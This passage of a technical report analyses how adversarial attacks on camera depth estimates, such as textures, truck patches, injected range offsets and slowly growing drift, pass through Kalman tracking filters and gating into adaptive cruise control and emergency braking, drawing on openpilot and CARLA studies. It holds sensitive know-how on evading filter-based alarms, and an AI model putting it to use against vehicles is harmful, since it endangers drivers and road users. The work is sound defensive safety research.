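Changing the texture of the object's surface alone caused hits to be reported as misses. In the fly model, a second small network also estimated position and speed less accurately from the model's activity, so the attack damaged the motion estimate as well as the final classification.

The textures worked by disturbing a simple signal of approach. When an object expands in the image, a bright spot at one point appears slightly farther from the centre a moment later. Garcia-Duran and colleagues measured how strongly neighbouring points matched in this way after 80 ms. They then designed a texture to reverse the match, without using the network, and the fly model's estimated probability of a hit fell to about 0.3. A texture that strengthened the match left it above 0.8. A surface pattern can therefore produce a signal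 of contraction while the object's outline is growing.

RAFT was more resistant to attacks that used its internals when it refined its estimate 12 times instead of 6. In a simpler network, using 5 or 10 frames instead of 2 helped against ordinary disturbances such as noise and flicker.

It is unclear how much of this applies to cars. The task had only two possible answers and did not include a TTC in seconds, the objects were plain shapes without a road, and some expanded far faster than a lead vehicle 30 m away. But the result does show that we can't assume image growth is safe to use just because it needs no depth estimate.

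## Tracking filters: which errors are smoothed away

Subtracting one range reading from the next gives a very noisy closing speed. A tracking filter reduces this noise by combining readings from many frames. Most driving software uses a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of range and closing speed and revises both with each new reading.

### Predict, compare, correct

The simplest version assumes that the closing speed stays the same from one frame to the next. If x is the estimated range, c the estimated closing speed and Δt the time between frames, the filter first predicts where the lead vehicle should be now:

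x_p = x − c × Δt

It then compares the new range reading M with the prediction. The difference is the mismatch m (engineers call it the innovation):

m = M − x_p

Finally it corrects both estimates by a fraction of the mismatch:

new range = x_p + K_x × m

new closing speed = c − K_c × m

The fractions K_x and K_c are called gains. The gain for the range is

K_x = P / (P + σ²)

where P is the variance of the predicted range and σ² the variance of a reading. If the readings are noisy compared with the prediction, the gain is small and the filter changes its estimate slowly.

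In the running scene, with σ = 0.3 m and a filter that allows for random accelerations of about 3 m/s², the standard deviation of the predicted range settles at 0.15 m. The range gain is therefore 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.09) = 0.2, and the speed gain settles at about 0.45 m/s per metre of mismatch. If the filter predicts 30.0 m and the reading is 30.3 m, the new range estimate is 30.06 m and the estimated closing speed falls from 10 to 9.87 m/s.

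The filter's gains depend on the assumed noise, not on the readings. A reading that is 12 m off therefore gets the same weight as one that is 12 cm off, unless a separate check removes it first.

### Gating, matching and coasting

That check, called gating, rejects a reading if its mismatch is too large relative to the normal spread, for example more than three standard deviations. In the running filter the normal spread is √(P + σ²), or 0.34 m, so the gate extends about 1 m on either side of the prediction.

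With several vehicles in view, the software also has to decide which detection belongs to which track (its record of one vehicle over time). *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The software measures how far each detection lies from each predicted track, in units of the expected spread, and the Hungarian algorithm picks the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Many trackers that work on the camera image instead use the overlap between predicted and detected boxes.

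If no detection fits a track, the filter skips the correction and continues with predictions alone, which is called coasting. According to the documentation for MathWorks' *multiObjectTracker*, a commercial tracking tool, a detection that fits no track starts a tentative new track. The tracker confirms this track only after further detections.

Trackers vary widely in how long they keep an undetected track and how quickly they confirm a new one. MathWorks' *Forward Collision Warning Using Sensor Fusion*, a worked example for a car with camera and radar, deletes a track after five missed updates in a row, or 0.25 s at 20 updates a second. It confirms a new track after two detections in three updates. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation to keep an undetected track for 2 s and to confirm a new one after 0.2 s, which would be 40 and 4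 frames at 20 frames a second.

### Four inputs to the same filter

The table shows how the running filter responds to four disturbances, each starting when the lead vehicle is 30 m away. The estimates exclude random noise and are for one second later, when the true distance is 20 m, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the TTC is 2.0 s. The last column assumes the 1 m gate and the five-frame deletion limit, except in the last row, which needs a longer limit.

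| Input | Largest mismatch | After 1 s, without a gate | After 1 s, with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-frame jump of +12 m | 12 m | 19.8 m, 10.9 m/s, 1.8 s | 20 m, 10 m/s, 2.0 s |
| Lasting jump of +12 m | 12 m | 33.5 m, 6.4 m/s, 5.2 s | 32 m, about 10 m/s, 3.2 s (new track) |
| Far error growing by 0.15 m a frame | 0.48 m | 22.9 m, 7.0 m/s, 3.3 s | almost the same as without a gate |
| Target loss for half a second | none | 20 m, 10 m/s, 2.0 s | 20 m, 10 m/s, 2.0 s |

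When the range reading jumps by 12 m for one frame, a filter without a gate reduces the error to 2.4 m, but its estimate of closing speed drops from 10 to 4.6 m/s in that frame. This raises the TTC from 3.0 s to 7.0 s. The closing speed takes about a third of a second to recover and then overshoots to 11.3 m/s. With a gate, the filter rejects the reading, coasts on its prediction for one frame and then resumes normal tracking.

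After a lasting jump in the readings, an ungated filter follows the new values with a delay. Its model can account for the jump only as motion, so from the third frame to the fourteenth it estimates that the lead vehicle is pulling away, at up to 7.4 m/s. The estimated closing speed is not correct again until about 1.3 s after the jump, and by then the true distance is below 17 m.

A gate rejects every reading at the new distance, so the old track coasts while the rejected readings start a second track 12 m farther away. MathWorks' example bases its warnings on the nearest confirmed track in the lane, which would be the old, correct one until the tracker deletes it after a quarter of a second. Only the wrong track then remains. Its closing speed is roughly correct once it has enough readings, so the jump has become an ordinary offset error. If the tracker waited 2 s before deleting a coasting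 track, the correct one would survive until the lead vehicle was 10 m away. The gate widens during coasting because the prediction becomes less certain, but in this filter it would take more than 4 s to reach 12 m.

A lasting jump toward the camera passes the tracking filter sooner because the new track is the nearest one. The software uses that track as soon as it is confirmed, which takes two to four frames.

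The growing error is much smaller than the other disturbances at first, but the filter does almost nothing against it because it cannot distinguish a range error growing by 3 m/s from a lead vehicle driving 3 m/s faster. The mismatch peaks at 0.48 m in the seventh frame and falls to about 0.1 m after one second, because by then the filter has adopted the false speed. The estimated closing speed is 8.2 m/s after half a second and 7.0 m/s after one second.

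Ten missing frames, or half a second without detections, do no harm if the lead vehicle keeps its speed and the tracker allows ten misses. If the lead vehicle begins to brake at 6 m/s² just as the detections stop, the estimated range is 0.75 m too long after half a second, and the estimated closing speed is 10 m/s when the true value is 13 m/s. The first reading after the gap still falls inside the widened gate, so the tracker keeps the track. With MathWorks' limit of five missed updates, a camera-only tracker would delete the track halfway through the gap. MathWorks can use such a short limit because radar detections also update the track.

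Whether a track survives longer losses depends on the deletion limit. In the road test by Cheng and colleagues, PointPillars detected the patched car in about one frame out of 19. They analysed only five frames a second, but at the running scene's 20 frames a second, the same detection rate would put evenly spaced detections 0.95 s apart. With the limit of five missed updates, the tracker would delete the track during that gap. An isolated detection would not be enough to confirm a new track, so the tracker would lose the car completely even though the detector still found it occasionally. With the 2 s limit, an existing track would survive, provided the few detections placed the car close to its predicted distance.

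If a constant scale or offset error is already present when the track starts, the tracking filter passes it on in full, because the readings are all consistent with one another.

### Slow errors and alarms

Control engineers have studied the third case in general terms, usually for signals other than range. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) adds a gradually increasing error to a car's measured sideways position. The filter's estimate follows the error, so the error adds little to the mismatch between measured and predicted position, and the steering then moves the car off course.

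Software can raise an alarm when mismatches become unusually large over time. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) derives a limit to this method. The filter's expected spread does not depend on the readings, so the attack does not change it. As long as the attack shifts the mismatches by less than their normal noise, the alarm goes off roughly as often as it would without an attack. In the running scene, the growing error briefly causes a larger shift, with a peak of 0.48 m against a normal spread of 0.34 m, but a slower onset would keep the shift below the noise.

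Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, also conclude that a Kalman filter handles random noise better than sustained false values, although they falsified the car's own speed rather than the range.

### The cost of a tighter gate

The obvious response is to narrow the gate, but real events also produce mismatches. When a lead vehicle brakes steadily, a filter that assumes constant speed lags behind. After about a second the mismatch settles at

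m = a × Δt / K_c

where a is the deceleration. At 6 m/s² this is 0.67 m, more than the growing error ever causes. A gate that catches the attack will therefore catch a braking car first. The table gives approximate rejection rates for three gate widths, treating each frame separately.

| Gate | Normal readings rejected | Readings rejected at the peak of the growing error | Readings rejected while the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² |
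|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 m (2 standard deviations) | 5% | 29% | 50% |
| 1.0 m (3 standard deviations) | 0.3% | 6% | 15% |
| 1.7 m (5 standard deviations) | almost none | almost none | 0.1% |

A narrow gate could do more harm than these figures show, because each rejected reading leaves the estimate further behind and makes the next correct reading more likely to be rejected too. All three gates reject the 12 m jump, so there is little reason to choose the narrowest for isolated jumps.

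A car that cuts in from the next lane at 18 m, while the tracked vehicle is at 30 m, produces a reading 12 m nearer than the prediction, just as an attack could. The gate keeps this reading out of the old track, so how soon the car behind reacts depends on how quickly the tracker confirms a new one. Waiting four frames instead of two would filter out more false detections but delay the reaction by another tenth of a second.

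MathWorks similarly advises raising its assignment threshold if detections that belong to a track are left out, and lowering it if tracks are assigned detections that are too far away. The example uses 35, slightly above the default of 30. Its filter also estimates acceleration, which removes the lag behind a steadily braking car, but false readings can then distort the acceleration estimate too.

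A gate can also act gradually instead of either accepting or rejecting a reading outright. *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) compares the obstacle distance from a depth camera with that from a laser scanner on a small test car. While the two agree, the software uses the camera distance unchanged. As they diverge, it gives more weight to a corrected distance based on a forecast from earlier readings. Under the strongest simulated disturbance, the typical error was about 35% lower than with the best forecasting method in the comparison. A car without a second sensor can't check its camera this way.

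### Delayed and false collision warnings

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of how false readings affect a warning filter. Its simulations built on MathWorks' example and ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, at 20 frames a second. The filter received distance and speed from both a camera and a radar.

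The attacker in this study directly changes the camera's distance and speed readings, but not the radar's. The simulator supplied the camera distances from its exact depth map, so there was no depth network to attack. The attacker knows the filter's settings and the current readings but not future ones. Altered distances must lie between 0 and 75 m, and altered speeds within ±30 m/s.

Ma and colleagues plan the changes with model predictive control. In every frame, the program predicts the coming readings and searches for the smallest series of changes that would produce the desired warning later without altering the warnings before then. It applies only the change for the current frame, then recalculates in the next. The program plans ahead because earlier readings still influence the filter's estimate when the warning is due.

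In the first scenario, the car drives at 27 m/s toward a lead vehicle at 17 m/s, so the closing speed is 10 m/s, as in the running scene. The system shows a red warning when the distance falls below

1.2 × c + c² / (0.8 × g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². At 10 m/s this is 24.8 m. Without an attack, the simulated driver reacts after 1.2 s and starts braking 14.6 m from the lead vehicle, just enough for the 12.8 m that braking takes. The attack suppressed the first ten red warnings. This half-second delay left 9.6 m for braking, and the cars would collide.

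In the second scenario, the lead vehicle is 1 m/s faster, so there is no danger ahead, but another car follows 7 m behind. The attack produced 39 frames of false red warnings, against a target of 40. A driver who obeyed them would brake for about 2 s, long enough for an inattentive driver behind to hit the car.

Planning helped the attack in both scenarios. In the first, the attack needed planning to suppress all ten warnings, and 1.25 s of preparation was enough. A cruder attack that always made the largest allowed change also suppressed all ten, but it altered the warning light in 23 of the 25 frames before the target period.

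These results show that correct radar readings do not protect a filter that simply combines them with false camera readings. The results are harder to apply to attacks on depth estimates, partly because the changes were so large. The attacker suppressed all ten warnings only when allowed to change the camera's speed readings by up to 18 m/s. With a limit of 16 m/s, only four warnings disappeared, and with 14 m/s, none did.

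In the simulation, the camera's speed estimate is calculated from the change in distance between two frames, so an extra 18 m/s corresponds to an extra 0.9 m per frame. Over ten frames, the distance would have to be wrong by 9 m to match. Ma and colleagues let the attacker set distance and speed separately, and in the first scenario the attacker mostly manipulated the speed. A false depth map would normally change both together.

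The study also leaves out the defences described above. Ma and colleagues removed outliers from the recorded readings before the attack and assumed that every reading already belonged to the right track. A gate might well have rejected some of the altered readings. In the second scenario, the filter's estimate of the lead vehicle's acceleration stayed near −30 m/s² for a while. A simple plausibility check would have flagged this value, because it is about three times the deceleration a car can achieve on a dry road.

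### Attacks on the track itself

Jia and colleagues were the first to attack a detector and tracker together, but their figures are now mainly of historical interest. They used YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, on 20 short clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. Simply hiding a vehicle from the detector had little effect, because the tracker kept predicting the vehicle's position without new detections. With the recommended limit of 2 s without a detection, at 30 frames a second, an attack had to hide the vehicle for 60 consecutive frames to be sure of deleting its track.

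Moving the detected box slightly worked far better than hiding the vehicle. The tracker calculated a false speed from the shifted box and predicted the vehicle's next position in the wrong place. When the correct detections returned, they no longer matched the track. Attacking two or three frames was enough on average, and attacking three succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for hiding the vehicle. Attacking a single frame succeeded in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. The false track could persist for up to 2 s, while the real vehicle went untracked for the 0.2 s needed to start a new track.

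These were boxes in the image, and the attacks moved vehicles sideways, into or out of the car's path. The running filter would be somewhat harder to mislead about distance. Even if every reading lay at the edge of the 1 m gate, a correct reading would fall outside the gate only after four or five frames. One such reading changes the closing speed by only 0.45 m/s.

Newer tests come closer to testing attacked distances but still don't measure their effect on closing speed. Wu and colleagues altered every image in 300-frame CARLA sequences and ran two detectors with four trackers. With YOLOv3, a combined score for detection and tracking (HOTA) fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. Much of this drop came from many small false boxes, so it reveals little about whether the lead vehicle's track survived. In the first frames, which had few false boxes, the trackers were largely unaffected.

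In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), Ju, Zhang and colleagues attacked 3D boxes, which do contain distance. They edited a fixed camouflage pattern onto vehicles in nuScenes images. As the camera's viewing angle changed, the error in the box grew over three frames, making the vehicle appear to cut into the car's path. The pattern was designed to do this while keeping the box's size, heading and confidence close to normal. They passed the boxes through two trackers, AB3DMOT and CenterTrack, and then through motion-prediction and path-planning software. Up to 87.5% of the attacks ended in unnecessary hard braking. This supports the calculation for the growing error, since an error that develops like real motion survives tracking, but the study doesn't isolate errors in distance.

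Tsai and colleagues tested target loss on their small car with a patch that hid a stop sign from the detector. Without their correction, the attack spoiled the braking in 50% of trials when the patch was active for half a second (seven or eight lost frames), 90% at one second and 100% at three seconds. The calculation for the running scene is more favourable because it assumes an existing track, a lead vehicle at constant speed and a tracker that waits long enough.

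## Cruise control, collision warning and emergency braking

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls the gap to the lead vehicle, so it needs the range and the relative speed. Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually act on the time to collision (TTC). The same range error can therefore affect one function but not another.

### What cruise control does with a wrong range

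Guo, Dipalma and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, give the safe distance that openpilot's ACC used in version 0.8.3:

safe distance = 1.8 × v + 1.8 × (v − v_L) + (v² − v_L²) / (2 × g) + 4

Here v is the car's own speed, v_L is the lead vehicle's speed and g is 9.81 m/s². The rule is meant to leave enough room for the two vehicles to stop 4 m apart if the lead vehicle brakes hard and the car behind brakes equally hard 1.8 s later. The table applies the rule to the running scene. Its last column gives the constant deceleration that would just avoid a collision if the readings were correct.

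| Error | Range | Estimated speed of lead vehicle | Safe distance | Shortfall | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 10 m/s | 73 m | 43 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Far scale, factor 1.4 | 42 m | 6 m/s | 84 m | 42 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| Far offset, +12 m | 42 m | 10 m/s | 73 m | 31 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| Far drift, +12 m and growing by 3 m/s | 42 m | 13 m/s | 64 m | 22 m | 0.6 m/s² |

ACC would slow down in all four cases because the car is too close. It might brake harder than necessary under the scale error, because the lead vehicle seems slower than it is. It would probably brake too gently under the drift.

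Constant errors matter more when the car is following another vehicle. If both vehicles drive at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 40 m. With a scale factor of 1.4, the system estimates a true gap of 40 m as 56 m, and the car would shorten the true gap to about 29 m, which is uncomfortable at 72 km/h but not a collision.

At low speed, the offset becomes more dangerous than the scale error. The rule sets a gap of 4 m when both vehicles have stopped. A scale error would reduce the true gap to 2.9 m, but with an offset of 12 m, the measured range would be 12 m at the moment of contact. A car following this rule would hit the lead vehicle as traffic slowed below about 16 km/h, unless another function intervened.

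### The simulated warning and braking thresholds

Two studies of openpilot provide thresholds for forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB). In one, Zhou and colleagues altered openpilot's camera images to increase its range output. The other is *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Both studies added the same type of AEB to a driving simulator because openpilot's own simulation has none.

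The warning comes when the TTC falls below

2.5 + v / 4.5

where 2.5 s is the assumed reaction time of the driver and v / 4.5 is the time a driver needs to stop from speed v at 4.5 m/s². (Chen and colleagues write the driver's deceleration as a symbol without giving a number.) The car then brakes by itself in three stages.

| Response | TTC threshold | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.5 + v / 4.5 | 6.9 s |
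| 90% braking | v / 3.8 | 5.3 s |
| 95% braking | v / 5.8 | 3.4 s |
| Full braking | v / 9.8 | 2.0 s |

The v / 3.8 for the first braking stage comes from Chen and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues print v / 2.8, which would be 7.1 s at 20 m/s, so the car would brake before it warned the driver. This is probably a misprint, since their diagram shows the warning first. Below about 18.5 m/s, the warning comes first with either version, and the two differ only in how early the braking begins.

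All of these thresholds depend on the car's own speed, not the closing speed. The simulated AEB compares the TTC with the time the car would need to stop completely, although a car behind a moving vehicle only has to slow to that vehicle's speed. As a result, the AEB brakes very early.

### Three readings of 42 m, three responses

The three far errors in the running scene all give a range of 42 m, but their TTCs are 3.0, 4.2 and 6.0 s. The simulated system would apply 95% braking in the first case and 90% in the second, but only issue a warning in the third. If the first stage used v / 2.8, the third case would also lead to 90% braking.

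When braking begins matters far more than the difference between 90% and 95%, which has little effect. The table gives the true distance at which each response would start if the error were already present during the approach and both cars kept their speed. The last column uses the red warning from MathWorks' tracking example, which depends on distance and closing speed rather than TTC.

| Error | TTC at 30 m | Response at 30 m | Warning starts | Braking starts | MathWorks warning starts |
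|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 s | 95% braking | 69 m | 53 m | 25 m |
| Far scale | 3.0 s | 95% braking | 69 m | 53 m | 30 m |
| Far offset | 4.2 s | 90% braking | 57 m | 41 m | 13 m |
| Far drift | 6.0 s | warning only | 39 m | 23 m | never |

At 90% braking on a dry road, or about 8.8 m/s², the car needs less than 6 m to lose 10 m/s, so it would avoid the collision in every row if the brakes stay on once applied. The early thresholds leave enough room even with the drift, which shortens the braking distance by 30 m.

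This margin would be too small if the error grew at 5 m/s instead of 3 m/s. At a true distance of 30 m, the estimated range would still be 42 m, but the TTC would be 8.4 s. The warning would come at a true distance of 15 m, and the TTC would stay above the braking threshold until it was too late to avoid the collision.

A system that brakes later has less room for error. If an AEB waits until the TTC is 1.5 s, it would start braking at 15 m with correct readings, which is enough, but the 12 m offset would delay braking until 3 m, which is too late. The MathWorks warning is also sensitive to these errors. The offset halves the distance at which it triggers, and the drift suppresses it. The scale error makes the warning come too early, because the exaggerated closing speed raises the warning distance by more than the error raises the estimated range.

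Smaller errors may not change the braking stage. The largest average far shift that He and colleagues measured for a box detector was 8.5%. If that shift is a scale error, the TTC stays at 3.0 s. If it is an offset of 2.6 m, the TTC rises to 3.3 s, which is still within the range for 95% braking, though each stage would start about a quarter of a second late. But the average doesn't show whether the error was changing from frame to frame. If it grew from zero to 8.5% within a second, the estimated closing speed would be about 7.4 m/s and the TTC would be 4.4 s, which falls one braking stage lower.

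### What UN Regulation 152 requires

UN Regulation 152 sets the rules for AEB in passenger cars and light vans. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces a recent version of the text. The system must detect an imminent forward collision, warn the driver and, if the driver doesn't respond, brake to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The regulation defines TTC as this report does. Australia plans to require such systems in new models from November 2027 and in all new cars a year later.

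The regulation is written mainly for urban driving. Zhou and colleagues followed its test protocol to check their simulated AEB. The car drove at 20, 42 and 58 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and at 30 and 58 km/h towards one moving at 20 km/h. The AEB prevented a collision in all five scenarios, each repeated 100 times. The speed in the running scene, 72 km/h, is higher than in any of these tests, and the attack experiments ran at 80 and 97 km/h. Passing the protocol is therefore weak evidence of how an AEB copes with an attack on a highway.

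The regulation also acknowledges that no system will work in all conditions. In January 2026, a UN working party had the reliability and performance of AEB on its agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026).

### Braking for no reason

A depth estimate that is too short can cause needless braking. Suppose the lead vehicle is 30 m ahead and travels at 18 m/s instead of 10 m/s. The closing speed is 2 m/s and the time to collision is 15 s, so neither a warning nor braking is necessary.

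A constant error that makes the lead vehicle appear too close has little effect here. Scaling the distance by 0.7 leaves the time to collision (TTC) at 15 s. An offset of −9 m reduces it to 10.5 s, still well above the warning threshold of 6.9 s. The car would brake only if the offset reached almost −20 m, making the lead vehicle appear about 10 m away.

A drift can do this with a much smaller error. If the estimated range shrinks by an extra 4 m/s, or 20 cm per frame, the estimated closing speed rises to 6 m/s and the TTC falls to 5 s. That is below the 5.3 s threshold, so the car brakes at 90%. The Kalman filter from the running scene delays this slightly. The TTC would be just over 6 s after half a second, which triggers a warning, and 4 s after one second, when the estimated range would be only 4 m too short.

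The danger is then a rear-end collision. At 90% braking, the car stops from 20 m/s in 2.3 s, over a distance of 23 m. A driver following 30 m behind, with the 2.5 s reaction time that both studies assume, would be less than 3 m from the stopped car when starting to brake. With a reaction time of 1 s, the same driver could stop in time.

UN Regulation 152 limits false braking only loosely. False warnings and false braking in real conditions should not be so frequent that drivers switch the system off. The regulation also allows the driver to override the system at any time, for example by steering or pressing the accelerator hard. But at 20 m/s, a driver who takes 2.5 s to react would press the accelerator only after the car had stopped. In both simulators, AEB commands take priority over the driver's, so the simulated driver can't cancel a false alarm.

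The regulation is now slightly stricter about when a system should act. An earlier version, published by UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, referred to a "potential" forward collision, while the recent one refers to an "imminent" collision. A later trigger reduces false braking but leaves less margin for the far errors described above.

### A patch on the back of a truck

Guo and colleagues put a printed patch, disguised as an advertisement, on the back of a box truck in the CARLA simulator. A car running openpilot followed the truck. They designed the patch to lower the network's confidence that there was a vehicle ahead, and to increase the estimated distance whenever the network did detect one.

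Both vehicles were travelling at about 40 mph (18 m/s) when the truck began to slow, 5 s into the run. Without the patch, the car stopped about 4 m behind the truck. With the patch, the car slowed at first. The patch took effect at 17 s, when the gap was 22.5 m. The car began to accelerate at 19.5 s and hit the truck at 26.6 s.

Missed detections and overestimated distances both contributed. Between 22.5 and 24.5 s, the network detected the truck again, but the car slowed only slightly because the estimated distance was much too large. Guo and colleagues explain that a false distance alone would have been less effective, because openpilot limits its acceleration while it detects a lead vehicle.

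These were early results, and the published details cover one run. The simulation had no AEB and no driver. More than 7 s passed between the first wrong acceleration and the crash, so an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake.

A later version, *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Guo, Sato and colleagues, 2023), reports the same outcome, unsafe acceleration followed by a rear-end collision. Its abstract mentions tests on unnamed "ACC products". Zhou and colleagues describe the work as an attack on a production ACC, but they also call openpilot a production system, so it is unclear whether the tests included a car manufacturer's own ACC.

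### Altered camera images in CARLA

Zhou and colleagues tested openpilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator, using a Honda Civic that approached a slower vehicle at 60 mph (27 m/s) from 75 m away. In the four scenarios, the lead vehicle held 35 mph, held 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph or accelerated from 35 to 50 mph. The attack altered the part of the camera image that showed the lead vehicle.

Without any safety functions, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Random changes to the same part of the image caused a collision in only 0.7% of runs, and a standard attack method limited to the computing time available between frames caused one in 53.4%. Timing was just as important. The attack began only when the car was too close to the lead vehicle and moving faster than it, and the collision rate fell to 3.5% when the attack began at a random moment instead.

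The abstract also reports an "82.6% higher evasion rate than baselines". According to the results section, 82.6% of runs ended in a collision when the simulated driver and openpilot's acceleration limits were active but AEB was either off or using the altered images. The comparison attacks caused no collisions under these conditions, so the difference from the baselines is also 82.6 percentage points. When AEB had its own unaltered camera, the collision rate was 48.7%.

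AEB intervened in every run with its own camera, yet almost half of these runs still ended in a collision. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the gradual change in the car's speed and position, which delayed the intervention. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the printed thresholds. Behind a vehicle at 35 mph, the car's initial TTC is 6.7 s, which is already below the threshold of 7.1 s given by v / 3.8 at the car's own speed. An AEB with correct readings should therefore have braked from the start, even without an attack. But Zhou and colleagues also report calibrating the safety functions to avoid false alarms, so the AEB in these runs probably braked later than the formulas suggest.

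In another test, they recorded the acceleration that the image attack had caused and replayed it as control commands, while AEB received unaltered camera images. The collision rate was 34.5%, compared with 82.6% when the images were altered. Many of the collisions in the image attack therefore depended on misleading AEB as well as ACC.

### Range errors injected into openpilot

Chen and colleagues used a newer version, openpilot 0.9.7, and a different simulator, MetaDrive. They added an error directly to openpilot's range output instead of placing a patch in the scene. The error was 10 m when the lead vehicle was less than 80 m away, rising to 15 m at distances below 25 m and 38 m below 20 m. This is a far error that resembles an offset, but with two sudden jumps.

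The car drove at 50 mph (22 m/s) and approached slower traffic. In five scenarios, the lead vehicle kept its speed, accelerated, slowed down, braked to a stop, or changed lanes to reveal a second vehicle ahead. In the sixth, another car cut in. Ten runs of each scenario from each of two starting distances gave 120 runs per configuration.

The table compares the two studies. The second study's accidents include a few in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

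| Active safety functions | Accidents, Zhou and colleagues | Accidents, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| AEB alone, attacked data | – | 80.8% |
| AEB alone, independent data | – | 0% |
| Driver and command limits, AEB off | 82.6% | 55.0% |
| Driver and command limits, AEB on attacked data | 82.6% | 49.2% |
| Driver and command limits, AEB on independent data | 48.7% | 0% |

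In both studies, AEB helps much less when it uses the attacked data, but their results differ on how well it works with independent data. The 0% figure fits the early thresholds better, but it is based on an ideal source that always supplies the correct range.

In the runs with AEB alone on attacked data, AEB braked in 19.2% of cases and prevented the accident each time. In the other cases, it did not brake and the accident happened.

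The likely reason is a low closing speed. The injected error changed the range but not the relative speed, so it lengthened the TTC most when the car was closing slowly. An offset of 12 m adds 1.2 s at 10 m/s but 6 s at 2 m/s. Suppose ACC has already slowed the car, which is now 15 m behind the lead vehicle and closing at 3 m/s. The true TTC is 5 s. With an error of 38 m, the system calculates almost 18 s and neither warns nor brakes, while ACC tries to close a gap that it measures as 53 m.

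Openpilot's own failures contributed to the accidents. When the lead vehicle was about 2 m away, openpilot stopped detecting it and accelerated. It also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them in the scenario where the lead vehicle braked to a stop. The 100% accident rate therefore overstates the effect of the attack by up to ten percentage points.

The injected errors are also harsher than those a real patch would probably cause. Chen and colleagues took them from Zhou and colleagues, who tested their image attack on 200 recorded highway videos. The average error in those videos was 18.7 m for lead vehicles less than 20 m away, 16.2 m for those 20 to 40 m away, and 14.5 m for those 40 to 60 m away. The simulation used an error of 38 m, about twice the largest of these averages. An injected error is present in every frame, while the patch on the truck stopped working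 for two seconds. A tracker with a gate might have rejected the final jump of 23 m.

With the smaller errors from the videos, the estimated range in the running scene would be about 46 m at a true distance of 30 m. The average error grows by roughly 1 m for every 10 m of approach, or about 1 m/s. If the software calculated speed from range, the TTC would be 5.1 s, just low enough for 90% braking. However, the averages come from many different videos, and openpilot estimates speed separately, so a real approach could be better or worse.

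Chen and colleagues also tried a learned controller that took over when openpilot's commands looked abnormal. It received correct sensor data and reduced forward collisions to 1.7% of runs. But in 65.8% of runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it, so the overall accident rate was much higher than with an independent AEB.

### Does AEB have its own sensor?

The regulation defines AEB by what the system does and doesn't mention a particular sensor. To find out which sensors manufacturers use, Zhou and colleagues looked at ten models that openpilot supports, from model years 2017 to 2023. Seven, all from Acura, Honda, Lexus and Toyota, combine a camera and a radar for AEB. For the other three, a Buick, a Cadillac and a GMC, the sensors vary or the description allows several possibilities.

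This selection is small. It has no cars from 2024 or later and none from Tesla or Subaru, which Zhou and colleagues cite as examples of camera-only ACC. It suggests that a second sensor was common in ordinary cars of the years it covers, but it can't show how common.

Even with a second sensor, a system may still depend on the camera. Radar measures distance and speed accurately but has difficulty telling a car from other objects. The version of openpilot that Guo and colleagues describe therefore uses the camera to determine whether there is a lead vehicle. If the camera loses the target and detection confidence falls below 50%, the software discards that lead, even if the radar has measured something at the right distance.

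If the camera does detect the vehicle, the software takes a weighted average of the camera and radar distances, so part of the camera's error remains. Zhou and colleagues added a simulated radar to openpilot and found that it reduced the range error under attack but didn't prevent the collisions. An AEB that could brake on the radar reading alone would avoid the camera's error but would have more false alarms from metal objects beside or above the road.

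A second camera protects better against some attacks than others. Zhou and colleagues altered the image data inside openpilot, so a separate AEB camera still delivered a correct picture. A patch on the lead vehicle would appear in both cameras' images. It might not affect both networks equally, but a second camera would still offer weaker protection than a sensor that measures distance physically. Some car models also lose their factory AEB when openpilot is connected, which removes the protection altogether.

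Only one test used a complete car, and it was small. Zhou and colleagues drove a 2020 Lexus NX with openpilot toward a dummy car from 50 m away, with the cruise speed set to 28 mph (12.5 m/s). The dummy was made of PVC pipe with a picture of a car's rear attached, and two remote-controlled robots moved it. Without the attack, the Lexus followed the dummy at a safe distance. With the attack, it hit the dummy even though AEB was on.

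The AEB warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 s before the impact. Under the simulated thresholds, a car at 12.5 m/s should warn at a TTC of 5.3 s, so this result supports the suspicion that real systems act much later than the simulated one. The result is weaker evidence about radar, because plastic pipe reflects radar poorly and a real car as the target might have triggered the brakes sooner.

### How much the driver can prevent

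In both studies, a simulated driver brakes 2.5 s after a warning or another sign of trouble, such as unexpected acceleration or a gap shorter than a car's length. With the published thresholds, AEB always brakes before the driver can respond to the warning if both functions use the same data. At 20 m/s, for example, the first braking stage begins 1.7 s after the warning. The driver therefore matters mainly when AEB is off or is using false data.

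Chen and colleagues report that when the driver was the only safeguard, the driver prevented 40% of the accidents that range errors would have caused. However, the accident rates in the same row of their results add up to 52%, which would mean that the driver prevented 48%. Faster reactions helped less than one might expect.

| Reaction time | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% |
| 1.5 s | 55.0% |
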